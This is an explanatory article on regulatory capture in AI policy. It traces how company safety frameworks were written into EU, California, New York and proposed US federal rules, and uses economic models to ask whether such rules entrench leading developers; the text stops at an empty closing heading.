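# Regulatory Capture and Industry-Written AI Safety Rules

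## What regulatory capture means and who the parties are

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry repeatedly steers its regulation away from the public interest and toward its own interests. Economists and political scientists developed the idea by studying railroads, airlines, broadcasters and banks. It has entered arguments about artificial intelligence because the companies that build the most capable models wrote their own safety procedures first, and laws, official codes and proposed standards bodies in the European Union and the United States have since built on those procedures.

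In a simplified case, Company A leads the market. It publishes a document saying which dangerous abilities it will look for in its models and what it will do if it finds them, and it hires a team to run the tests. Two years later, a legislature requires every developer above a certain size to publish such a document and follow it. Company A only has to change a few headings to comply. Company B, with a fraction of the staff, has to write a document and set up testing from scratch, or stay small enough to be exempt. The law may well make the public safer. It may also be milder than it would have been without Company A's involvement, and it may leave Company A with one fewer competitor. More than one of these can be true at once, and an observer can't tell which are true from the sequence of events alone.

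### The terms the rules use

Company A's document is a safety framework. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published one in 2023 called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Most firms that write these frameworks are frontier developers, meaning companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, though each law defines the term differently.

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts little by little until the output is useful. Anyone who has the weights file can run the model. Under closed deployment, the developer keeps the file on its own servers and sells access, so it can watch for misuse and cut off a customer. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model, and the developer cannot withdraw the copies.

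Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Lawmakers find it convenient because developers can estimate it in advance and because it roughly tracks a model's cost and capability. A rule with a compute threshold covers only models trained with more than a set amount, such as 10^26 operations.

### From Stigler to unintended influence

People suspected regulators of siding with industry before there was a theory of regulatory capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. He predicted that the commission supervising the railroads would increasingly take the railroads' view as it aged. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that scholars have quoted this letter ever since as evidence of capture, although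 it records only the forecast of one man with a stake in the matter.

The theory dates from 1971, when the Chicago economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation*, treated regulation as something that industries demand and politicians supply. An industry can want four things from the state: money, control over the entry of new rivals, restraints on substitute products (or help for complementary ones), and fixed prices. Barriers to entry have an advantage over money, because every newcomer to the industry would claim a share of the money. Industries can win such favours because each voter loses only a little and has small reason to study the matter, while each firm gains a lot and has strong reason to organise. Stigler concluded that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit.

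Stigler's main example was trucking. By the early 1930s trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railroads, and every state limited truck size and weight. Texas and Louisiana limited payloads to 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroads, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served one. Across the states, he found stricter limits where rail hauls were short and trucks therefore threatened the railroads most.

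The evidence for Stigler's thesis was limited. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that states with long rail hauls may simply have had fewer people per mile, so heavy trucks would have endangered fewer of them. Within a few years of Stigler's article, the United States also deregulated airlines and trucking, and it adopted new environmental and consumer rules despite business opposition. Carrigan and Coglianese add that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. His colleague Sam Peltzman revised the theory in 1976, arguing that a regulator seeking political support balances industry against consumers, so the industry gets only part of what it wants.

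In later accounts, capture doesn't require anyone to buy influence. Regulators may come to see problems as the industry does without being bribed or pressured, which is called cognitive or cultural capture. Bruce Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" theory describes a different path. Baptists support a ban on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, bootleggers support it because they profit from it, and the law passes with help from both. R Street, an American think tank that favours free markets, applies this to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and established firms as the bootleggers. It grants that the advocates are mostly sincere and that firms may share their worries, but argues that the effect on smaller competitors is the same whatever their motives.

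Scholars still disagree about whether capture requires the industry to intend harm. Carpenter and Moss apply the term only where regulation has moved "by the intent and action of the industry itself", and they expect anyone alleging capture to show that intent, which is a demanding test. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture for AI policy and requires only an outcome against the public interest and industry influence that produced it. If a developer sincerely believes in its own safety framework and persuades a legislature to copy it, and the resulting law works against the public interest, that is capture under the 2024 definition but closer to a mistake under Carpenter and Moss's. The difference matters for AI because some of the developers that promote safety rules do seem to believe in them.

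Capture also comes in degrees. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter express the public's net benefit from a regulation as B − K − C, where B is its benefits, K is its ordinary costs and C is what industry influence takes away. Capture is weak if the rule is still worth having despite that loss, and strong if it is not. For example, suppose a testing requirement prevents harm worth 10 and costs 4 to run. If developers persuade the regulator to drop the most useful tests and the public loses 3, the rule still yields 3, and repealing it would make things worse. If the public loses 7, having no rule would be better, and replacing it with a new one might be too. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare, yet people who allege capture often recommend deregulation, which follows only when capture is strong.

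### Weakening and entrenchment

Industry influence can distort a rule in two ways. It can weaken the rule, making it laxer for everyone it covers, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. Their likely examples include rulings in the 1990s and early 2000s that exempted institutions supervised by two federal banking agencies from state mortgage laws. The agencies issued those rulings themselves. Influence can also entrench established firms, or incumbents, by making the rule more burdensome for their rivals. Stigler's example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airline to start up since the board's creation in 1938.

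A leading firm that wants to weaken regulation will ask for higher thresholds, wider exemptions and vaguer duties, whereas one that wants to entrench its position will ask for more regulation, provided the burden falls harder on its competitors. Economists call this second strategy raising rivals' costs. So when a frontier developer endorses a safety law, the endorsement supports a charge of entrenchment and, on its face, counts against a charge of weakening, although the firm may have weakened the bill before endorsing it. If a critic treats both support for one bill and opposition to the next as proof of capture, without saying which kind, nothing the firm does could count against the critic's theory.

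A mixed case fits Company A best. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to codify what they already do. They then avoid spending more on compliance, while their competitors have to meet the same standard. Such a company would support requirements up to its current practice and oppose stricter ones, so its lobbying would look responsible or obstructive depending on how strict each bill was.

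Moss and Carpenter think that industry now presses to shrink regulation considerably more often than to expand it, partly because general health, safety and environmental regulators have replaced regulators devoted to one industry. That reasoning applies only partly to AI, since frontier AI rules are safety rules aimed at a handful of firms in one industry. Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. Most interviewees feared weak rules or none, and only three discussed the use of policy to affect competition. One of the three, a think-tank executive, said that developers were not yet seeking regulatory barriers because they had not yet commercialised their products. An economist said that talk of such barriers made no sense when a training run costs a billion dollars.

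Those answers are now dated. By November 2026, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, was discussing the big American laboratories' warnings of risk alongside the cheaper Chinese open-weight models that were eroding their commercial edge. A firm with sales to defend has a motive for entrenchment that it lacked in early 2024, but this doesn't show that any firm acted on that motive. The interviews also leave out the firms' own account, because Wei and colleagues approached nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

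### Influence that is not capture

Most contact between an industry and its regulator is ordinary. Officials ask developers how to test a model because they need to learn how, and Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as inevitable and desirable for that reason. Lobbying is openly arguing for a private interest. It is not capture if it fails, or if it leads to a policy that also serves the public. A bad law is not capture either if industry had no part in it.

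Even a result that plainly favours industry is little evidence of capture by itself. Moss and Carpenter cite the political scientist Nolan McCarty's work on complex fields, where a regulator must get specialised information from the firms it oversees. Its decisions may then lean toward those firms, but the public may still do better than under a ban or no regulation. Good rules can also be harder on small firms than large ones. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) relays Peltzman's examples: large drug companies handle the cost of proving a medicine safe and effective far better than small innovators do, and the American bank-safety rules of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the business.

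Sometimes the industry and the public want the same thing. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission declined to widen the broadcast band, and later writers attributed this to quiet pressure from established stations that wanted no competitors. When the historian David Moss and Jonathan Decker reviewed the record, they found essentially no evidence of such pressure. Listeners and manufacturers had also backed the decision, because it kept costs down and reception clear. A safety law that Anthropic and its critics both support could be a similar case, but their support alone isn't enough to tell whether it is.

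### The parties and what they claim

The leading closed developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, already have frameworks and the staff to run them. They compete with each other and do not always want the same rule. Fixed costs are a heavier burden for smaller developers. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), a proposal for an early-warning system, warns that heavy compliance costs can unintentionally entrench incumbents if only large laboratories can afford them, so it recommends requirements in proportion to capability. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) says that proportionate requirements help but do not remove the disadvantage, and concludes that the laboratories under judgement "must not write the rules".

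Open-weight developers such as DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France have particular difficulty with any duty that assumes they control a model after release. Such challengers can seek weaker rules just as readily as the largest companies. Two experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister with a stake in Mistral, who lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company.

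Regulators, including the European Commission and the American federal evaluator CAISI, usually know much less about a model than its maker does. They also have interests of their own. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* describes an inverse of capture, in which a powerful regulator punishes laboratories that have fallen out of political favour, so reducing industry influence does not by itself bring regulation closer to the public interest. Outside evaluators test models independently but depend on developers for access to them. Civil society, meaning advocacy groups, think tanks and academics, speaks for people who take no part in drafting the rules, but it has fewer resources than industry, which hired 85 percent of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023, by a count that Wei and colleagues cite. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025)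 lists education, health care, law and the media among other established interests whose livelihoods AI threatens and who could therefore put pressure on an AI regulator.

Critics of entrenchment claim that safety rules raise costs for smaller firms and so protect the companies that helped design the rules. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* reported that Joe Lonsdale, himself an investor in Anthropic, warned of an oligopoly in September 2026. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, prefers general law to new AI statutes. Critics of weakening say that the industry is weakening rules the public needs. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, takes this view. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but would not leave it to Anthropic and OpenAI.

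Those who defend basing rules on company frameworks answer that most people who understand these systems work for the developers, and that a rule based on tried practice is more likely to work than one written without those people. They see any compliance advantage for the largest firms as a by-product of targeting the most dangerous models. Both camps have interests at stake. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations of capture, including those from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has money in AI companies and has campaigned against regulating them.

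## How company safety frameworks become legal requirements

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, about two years before any law required such a document. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model reached level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks, or if it showed an early ability to act autonomously. Anthropic promised not to release such a model until the safeguards for that level were in place. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three frameworks tied safeguards to capability thresholds, though they used different terms.

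Each company chose its own thresholds and could change them at will, and all three have since rewritten their documents. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) lists the versions current in June 2026 as OpenAI's second, Google DeepMind's third and Anthropic's version 3.1.

Sixteen companies, including these three, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable unless mitigated, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments turned the practice of a few companies into an international expectation. Governments could offer input on the thresholds, but each company still decided what was intolerable, and nobody could fine a company for breaking its commitments.

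### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains what that involves. Outside experts such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the drafting. In the first commitment, signatories agree to adopt a "state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework", so a type of document that Anthropic invented for itself became the starting point for compliance with European law.

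Signing the Code of Practice is optional. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a provider may use other appropriate methods to show that it meets the AI Act. But the Code gets most of its legal force from being the more convenient option, because the European Commission tells providers that they can rely on the safety chapter to comply, while a company that uses another method has to justify it.

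Signatories to the Code write their own criteria for acceptable risk and have to justify them. From 2 August 2026, however, the Commission can request information, demand access to a model or order a recall, so a public authority can contest the developer's judgement. It may not do so often. *From Code to Compliance*, by the European think tank interface, argues that the Code's success depends on political will and on institutions' capacity to enforce it.

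### California and New York

California first tried a stricter approach than requiring companies to have safety frameworks. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and would have created a state board to issue guidance and set auditing standards. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts. The state's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025.

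Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten matters, including capability thresholds, mitigations, outside assessment, security and internal governance. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis that legislative staff wrote shortly before passage, says the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures.

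The legislature defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in one incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. But the ten duties let each developer decide how likely such an event has to be before the developer withholds a model, so two companies could set very different limits and both comply.

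SB 53 had been tougher earlier in the same year. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments "to address opposition concerns" cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that caused actual harm, and removed independent audits that would have begun in 2030. An earlier committee analysis shows that the auditors would have checked developers against their own protocols. They would not have judged whether a protocol was good enough, so removing the audits made less difference than it might seem.

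Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, and New York soon used it as one. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) records that the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned the deployment of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Under that ban, the state attorney general could have argued in court that a release was unreasonable even if the developer had fully followed its framework. An earlier version from the New York State Senate went further, requiring annual audits and records of safety tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them.

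Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amendments aligning it with California's law. The amended text, in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It repeats California's ten framework duties almost word for word and has no deployment ban. Both legislatures also acknowledged that the idea came from industry, finding that the major developers had "voluntarily established" frameworks "as an industry best practice".

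New York's law is stricter than California's in some ways. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each matter, and they have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's financial regulator can write rules to implement the act and consider further reporting requirements. The amendments also removed some wording that favoured developers. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the earlier text would have required a harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. But on the central question of how much risk is too much, both states started with a public standard and ended with the developer's own. That looks like weakening, though either industry pressure or a governor's honest doubts about vague drafting could have produced the change.

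### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a federal bill that combines the state approach with an outside standard. Section 4(a) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a large frontier developer to write, follow and publish a framework. The required contents closely follow California's list and include thresholds, the decision to deploy, third-party assessment, security, incidents and governance. The bill omits California's separate item on applying mitigations, but it still defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks.

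The larger changes are outside section 4(a). Within 180 days of enactment, an official in the Department of Commerce would have to issue minimum requirements for frameworks, covering every item on the list. The largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a licensed outside body that assesses whether a framework is adequate, not just whether the developer followed it.

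The bill also treats mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. This would take the power to define acceptable risk away from the developer, at least on paper. But the test allows a more useful model to carry more risk, and the definition includes no method for weighing, say, faster drug discovery against a small chance of mass death. Each verifier would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and the Commerce official would have to find them adequate before granting a licence, so the people who choose those methods would decide much of what "acceptable" means.

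### Thresholds and weight security compared

Two elements appear at every stage, so they show what survived the move from company policy to law.

| Text | Capability thresholds | Security of model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy (2023) | Level 3 starts where a model substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early autonomy | Non-state attackers should be unlikely to steal the weights; states should face significant expense |
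| Seoul commitments (2024) | Company sets the point at which severe risk becomes intolerable | Company invests in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for unreleased weights |
| EU Code (2025) | Signatory defines measurable tiers based mainly on capabilities | Signatory names the attackers it aims to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders |
| SB 53 (2025) | Developer describes the thresholds it uses | Developer describes how it protects unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders |
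| RAISE, as amended (2026) | As in SB 53, but "in detail" | As in SB 53, but "in detail" |
| FRONTIER Act, section 4(a) (2026 bill) | Developer describes its thresholds and its tests against them; federal minimums would apply | Developer describes its cybersecurity for nonpublic weights; federal minimums would apply |

The state laws kept the structure of the company frameworks but dropped their content. Anthropic's 2023 policy set a rough standard for security, since a reader could ask whether a competent criminal gang could steal the weights. SB 53 requires companies to describe their security practices but sets no minimum standard for them. A company with weak security could comply by describing its practices accurately and continuing to follow them. The EU Code is closer to Anthropic's policy because signatories must name the attackers they are defending against.

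Some of the wording is older than any company framework. In July 2023, two months before Anthropic's policy, leading developers promised the White House to invest in safeguards for "unreleased model weights". The same phrase appears in the Seoul commitments, SB 53 and RAISE. So part of what now looks like industry practice began as an agreement between companies and a government.

Legislatures also added duties that the first company frameworks lacked. California and New York both require developers to report serious incidents to the state and to send it regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. SB 53 also protects certain employees who report dangers.

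### How practice acquires legal force

The simplest way to make a safety framework legally binding is to require the company to publish and follow it. Suppose Company A's framework prohibits releasing any model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, unless certain safeguards are running. Once the act is in force, if Company A releases such a model in New York without those safeguards, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. But if Company A first raises its threshold so that the model falls below it, the release complies with the framework. The company must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but the duty to follow its framework doesn't stop it from weakening that framework, so the main restraint is public criticism.

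A second route is for a law to refer to industry practice. Both state laws require frameworks to explain how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and the industry's consensus best practices. The FRONTIER Act has a similar provision. Such references keep a law current without new legislation, but they also let companies change the benchmark. It rises if the leading laboratories all adopt a better test, since a developer that doesn't use the test has to explain why, and it falls if they all abandon one.

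The EU Code's "state-of-the-art" commitment works in a similar way. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an American organisation that evaluates AI models, draws first on the Code and then on the common elements of company policies. A version released in November (METR, 2025) marks which passages come from the Code, which from SB 53 and which from neither. The passages from neither include best practices, which METR added because it reads the "state-of-the-art" commitment as requiring developers to meet and exceed them. One document can therefore serve both jurisdictions, and company practice fills gaps in the legal texts.

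Courts offer another route. Someone who sues a developer for negligence usually has to show that it failed to take reasonable care, and judges and juries look at what others in the trade do. A victim could use published frameworks to show that the developer ignored its own safeguards, and a developer could use them to show that it did everything its competitors did. But industry custom isn't decisive. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges that sank in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tug companies supplied them. A court could likewise find that the whole AI industry had been careless. In such cases a court decides what risk was acceptable, but only after the harm has occurred.

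Individuals cannot sue over a breach of New York's act itself, but the act's duties do not limit rights or remedies under other law, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026). A company that complies with its framework can therefore still be sued under other laws.

### OpenAI's blueprint and its critics

OpenAI proposed its own federal version on 2 June 2026, seven weeks before the date on the FRONTIER Act's text. It called the approach "reverse federalism", meaning that Congress should adopt nationally the common rules states had tried out, add to them and then override state laws on the same risks. Developers would publish frameworks and transparency reports, hire annual auditors, report incidents and secure unreleased weights. CAISI, the federal evaluator, would evaluate the most capable models before public release.

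Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI could recommend mitigations but could not approve or block a release. If it missed its deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could go ahead without penalty. OpenAI wrote that democratic governments, rather than companies acting alone, must determine the rules, but its proposal would give government more information about risk while leaving the final decision to developers. Khan, of the Institute for Security + Technology, concludes that the "mandatory" evaluation is closer to advisory and would bind developers least when CAISI was busiest.

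Khan reviewed the blueprint provision by provision and saw a particular danger in the order of events. Congress could abolish state rules in a day, but the evaluation methods and qualified assessors would take years to develop, so SB 53 would be gone before its replacement worked. The blueprint does not define "severe risk", the term on which its provisions on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability depend. OpenAI opposed any "blanket safe harbor" from liability, but it did not specify a standard of care or say whether compliance would excuse a developer or only count as evidence of care.

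Khan's most serious objection is that the blueprint would have CAISI develop its methods for tracking recursive self-improvement (AI speeding up AI development) with the companies, and partly from their data. "A neutral statute sitting on industry-authored benchmarks is, in effect, an industry regime", Khan writes. Khan accepts that some industry input is unavoidable and suggests publishing the methods, validating them independently and leaving final authorship to the public body. The government might also do the assessments itself, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to examine.

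The critique also helps explain why company practice so easily becomes law. Khan says Congress could set up the transparency requirements faster than any other part of the blueprint, because the published frameworks, SB 53 and the EU Code already provide templates. Legislators in a hurry tend to use an existing draft, so a company that writes the first one can influence the result without weakening anything afterwards.

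Frontier developers do not all want the same law. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic published one modelled on aviation regulation. If Congress adopted it, the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests, a decision now left to the developer.

### The case for codifying practice

The best argument for turning voluntary promises into law is that they are easy to break. Before SB 53, a California developer under commercial pressure could quietly ignore its own framework, and the state had no frontier-safety law to respond with. Legislators also found that some developers disclosed too little. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed that model cards, the documents companies publish with a new model, vary so widely that some models can falsely appear safer than others. A legal duty gives an attorney general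 something to enforce. It also adds little burden for a conscientious developer, since SB 53 lets it put the required report in the model card it already publishes.

Writing company practice into law need not leave the public worse off, because an enforceable promise is worth more than the same promise without enforcement. This argument is weaker when SB 53 is compared with SB 1047, or the amended RAISE Act with the version that New York's legislature first passed, because both earlier bills would have let the state reject a level of risk that the developer had accepted.

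The argument also assumes that companies will keep promising as much once breaking a promise can cost them money. A law that punishes only broken promises gives companies a reason to promise less, and a cautious lawyer might advise replacing "we will not release" with "we will consider whether to release". New York's requirement for detail makes this somewhat harder. The FRONTIER Act's federal minimums could do more if the official who writes them requires more than the companies already do.

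## When a safety rule gives established firms an advantage

Whether Company A benefits from a head start in complying with a safety law depends on how much its rivals shrink, where their customers go and what the rule costs Company A. In the early 1980s, economists worked out how these factors combine.

### Raising rivals' costs

In predatory pricing, a large firm sells at a loss until its competitors give up, then raises its prices. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) describes how the firm can get the same result more cheaply by making its competitors' operations more expensive. The firm doesn't have to lose money while it waits, and it can profit even if its rivals stay in business, because rivals with higher costs sell less. The paper includes government regulation among its examples, noting that a compulsory product standard "may exclude rivals while being virtually costless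 to the predator".

Their model has one leader and many small competitors. The small firms sell as much as they profitably can at the going price, and the leader serves the customers who are left. If a rule raises the small firms' costs, they sell less at any given price, so the leader can charge more for the same output. The leader is sure to gain if

Δp > ΔAC

where Δp is the rise in the price it can charge for its original output, and ΔAC is the rise in its own average cost per unit. Put simply, a leader gains from a rule when the extra profit from its rivals' contraction exceeds its own added cost.

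How much the price rises depends largely on how readily customers stop buying. For small changes in the model, Δp = ΔMC × s / (s + d), where ΔMC is what the rule adds to the small firms' cost of producing one more unit. If the price rose by a dollar, the small firms would supply s extra units and customers would stop buying d units. Suppose a rule adds $3 to the small firms' unit cost and $0.50 to the leader's. If s is 2 and d is 1, the leader can raise its price by $2 and keep $1.50 more on each unit. If d is 10 instead, the price rises by only $0.50, which only covers the leader's added cost.

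Salop and Scheffman add that a rule can raise a whole industry's profits even if it raises every firm's costs equally. This requires barriers that keep newcomers out, customers who will pay almost any price, and a rule that adds more to the cost of an extra unit than to average cost. Consumers usually lose when costs and prices go up, but they may still benefit overall if the rule makes the product more valuable to them, as a good safety rule might.

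### Fixed costs and costs that grow with use

A fixed cost is the same however much a firm sells. Writing a safety framework is a fixed cost, and the cost of employing a team to test models for dangerous abilities is mostly fixed too. A variable cost grows with use, like the cost of running a filter on every customer request.

A rule that raises variable costs gives a leading firm little advantage if that firm has to pay them too. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models businesses that compete with products built on a language model. In the model, a firm's profit falls when its own unit cost rises and grows when its competitors' unit costs rise, and the second effect is stronger the more alike their products are. With two firms, the equations imply that a firm gains from a rule only if its rival's unit cost rises by more than 2/γ times its own, where γ runs from 0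 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. Even when the products are nearly identical, the rule has to raise the rival's unit cost by more than twice as much. A requirement that every developer run a filter is unlikely to raise costs that unevenly.

Higher fixed costs can help a firm by driving rivals out of the market or discouraging them from entering. Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, show that a firm can profit even if its own fixed costs rise as much as its rivals', or more. Suppose that, before fixed costs, each firm in a market would earn $16 million if there were two firms and $9 million if there were three, which fits a standard model of competition. Three firms each have fixed costs of $6 million, so each makes $3 million. A new rule then adds $3 million to each firm's fixed costs. All three would now make nothing, so one leaves. The remaining two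 each make $7 million after paying the full cost of the rule, more than twice what they made before.

The firms in this example are identical, so the arithmetic can't show which of them leaves. Hviid and Olczak reason that a firm would not push for higher costs unless it planned to stay, and that its rivals will draw the same conclusion. They also show that a firm can exclude a somewhat more efficient rival by raising fixed costs, though it gains only if the added cost is less than the rival's departure is worth. They note that the cost of complying with regulation typically doesn't depend on output, and warn officials that a firm that seems to be arguing against its own interest may be hoping for fewer competitors.

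### A worked example

Suppose, again for illustration, that a safety law costs every developer, large or small, $20 million a year. The table shows the added cost as a share of revenue for three developers under different assumptions.

| Annual revenue | Nobody has a safety programme yet | The largest firm already spends $18 million | The same, with firms below $500 million exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
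| $10 billion | 0.2% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| $500 million | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| $50 million | 40% | 40% | 0% |

A safety law that is only a nuisance to the largest firm can put the smallest out of business. According to Reason's *The age of stupid—and self-serving—AI regulation is here!* (2026), Facebook founder Mark Zuckerberg told Congress in 2018 that a larger company like his has the resources to follow added rules, while a small one just starting out might find it harder.

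If the largest firm already spends $18 million on the same practices, the law adds only $2 million to its costs, though it still spends $20 million in total. Its rivals had saved money by not having a safety programme, and the law ends that saving. Both the leader's claim that the law levels the playing field and its rivals' complaint that it raised their costs are fair. These figures would be the same whether the leader supported the law to protect the public or to hurt its competitors, so we can't infer its motive from them.

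The exemption reverses the result for the smallest firm, which now pays nothing while the leader pays $20 million. The middle firm is no better off, because its revenue is not below the threshold. If the legislature raised the threshold slightly, only the leader would pay, and the law could not give it an advantage over either of the other firms.

An exemption from a safety rule can help a small firm compete as well as save it money. In *Safety vs. Performance*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024) model a new company trying to outperform an incumbent that faces stricter safety demands. Making an AI model safer reduces its performance somewhat, so the newcomer can succeed with limited training data even if the incumbent has an unlimited amount. The newcomer needs far more data as the two standards move closer together. With settings drawn from research on language models, halving the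 gap between the standards multiplies the data it needs by roughly eight, or by roughly fifteen when the gap is already small. The newcomer's advantage in this model comes from being allowed to be less safe, so the extra competition brings some added risk to the public.

### What entrenchment requires

For a safety rule to entrench a leading developer, four things generally have to be true:

- The rule covers the leader's rivals. A law that exempts startups can't entrench the leader against them, but it may still do so against a mid-sized firm.
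- Most of the cost is fixed, so that it weighs more heavily on firms with less revenue.
- Customers can't easily turn to suppliers outside the rule, such as a foreign developer whose model they can download and run themselves.
- The leader's own burden is small compared with what it gains from its rivals' losses. It can be large in absolute terms if the rule drives a competitor out.

Salop and Scheffman found in *Cost-Raising Strategies* (1987) that a company does not always need market power in the classical sense to raise its rivals' costs. This matters for AI because several companies compete at the frontier and none could set prices alone.

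### Bootleggers and Baptists

A firm that would gain from a rule still has to get it passed, and few legislators would vote for a rule whose stated purpose was to protect a market leader. Like the bootleggers, who needed the Baptists, the firm needs allies who have a better reason to support the rule.

Yandle based the theory in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) on personal experience. In 1976 Yandle joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a US government body, to review proposed regulations. Yandle expected to have to teach regulators some economics, but many already knew quite a lot. More surprisingly, the affected industries did not always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared that the council would eliminate those rules. Yandle concluded that firms wanted protection from competition and technological change, and that a well-designed regulation could provide it while appearing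 to serve only the public. In one of the article's examples, thirteenth-century London weavers obtained a provision in Magna Carta that required all cloth in the realm to match London's dimensions, which made their existing practice a legal duty for everyone.

Regulators have their own reasons to accept such rules. Yandle argued that they try to limit mistakes, enforcement costs and trouble with legislators, and that simple, uniform rules help with the first two. But a uniform rule with a fixed cost burdens small firms most, so a regulator who only wants a rule that is easy to enforce can entrench established firms without meaning to.

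Lobbying also has fixed costs. R Street points out that large incumbents have already paid to organise themselves politically, while companies that don't yet exist have nobody to represent them.

The theory explains how such coalitions form, but it is a poor test of whether a particular law is bad. Almost any popular safety rule will benefit some firm, and the moral advocates may be right. Yandle described the original version of the theory as "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. The four conditions for entrenchment are more useful here because an observer can check them against the text of a law.

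*David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) describes a dispute from August 2026. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win strict rules that only it could easily follow. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company tries to make proposals that slow down frontier developers and favour smaller ones. He said many of the rules it had supported exempted firms with low revenue or low spending on training, or applied only to the most advanced models.

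If the exemptions work as Amodei described, Sacks's charge largely fails for startups. It could still apply to a developer just large enough for the law to cover, which may be the rival that matters most to Anthropic. Kahn grants that big companies comply more cheaply but argues that the public is still better off with rules, noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety regulations. The comparison supports having rules but is less reassuring about competition, since opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model, and losing a competitor does more harm in a market with only a few.

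### Effects that complicate the calculation

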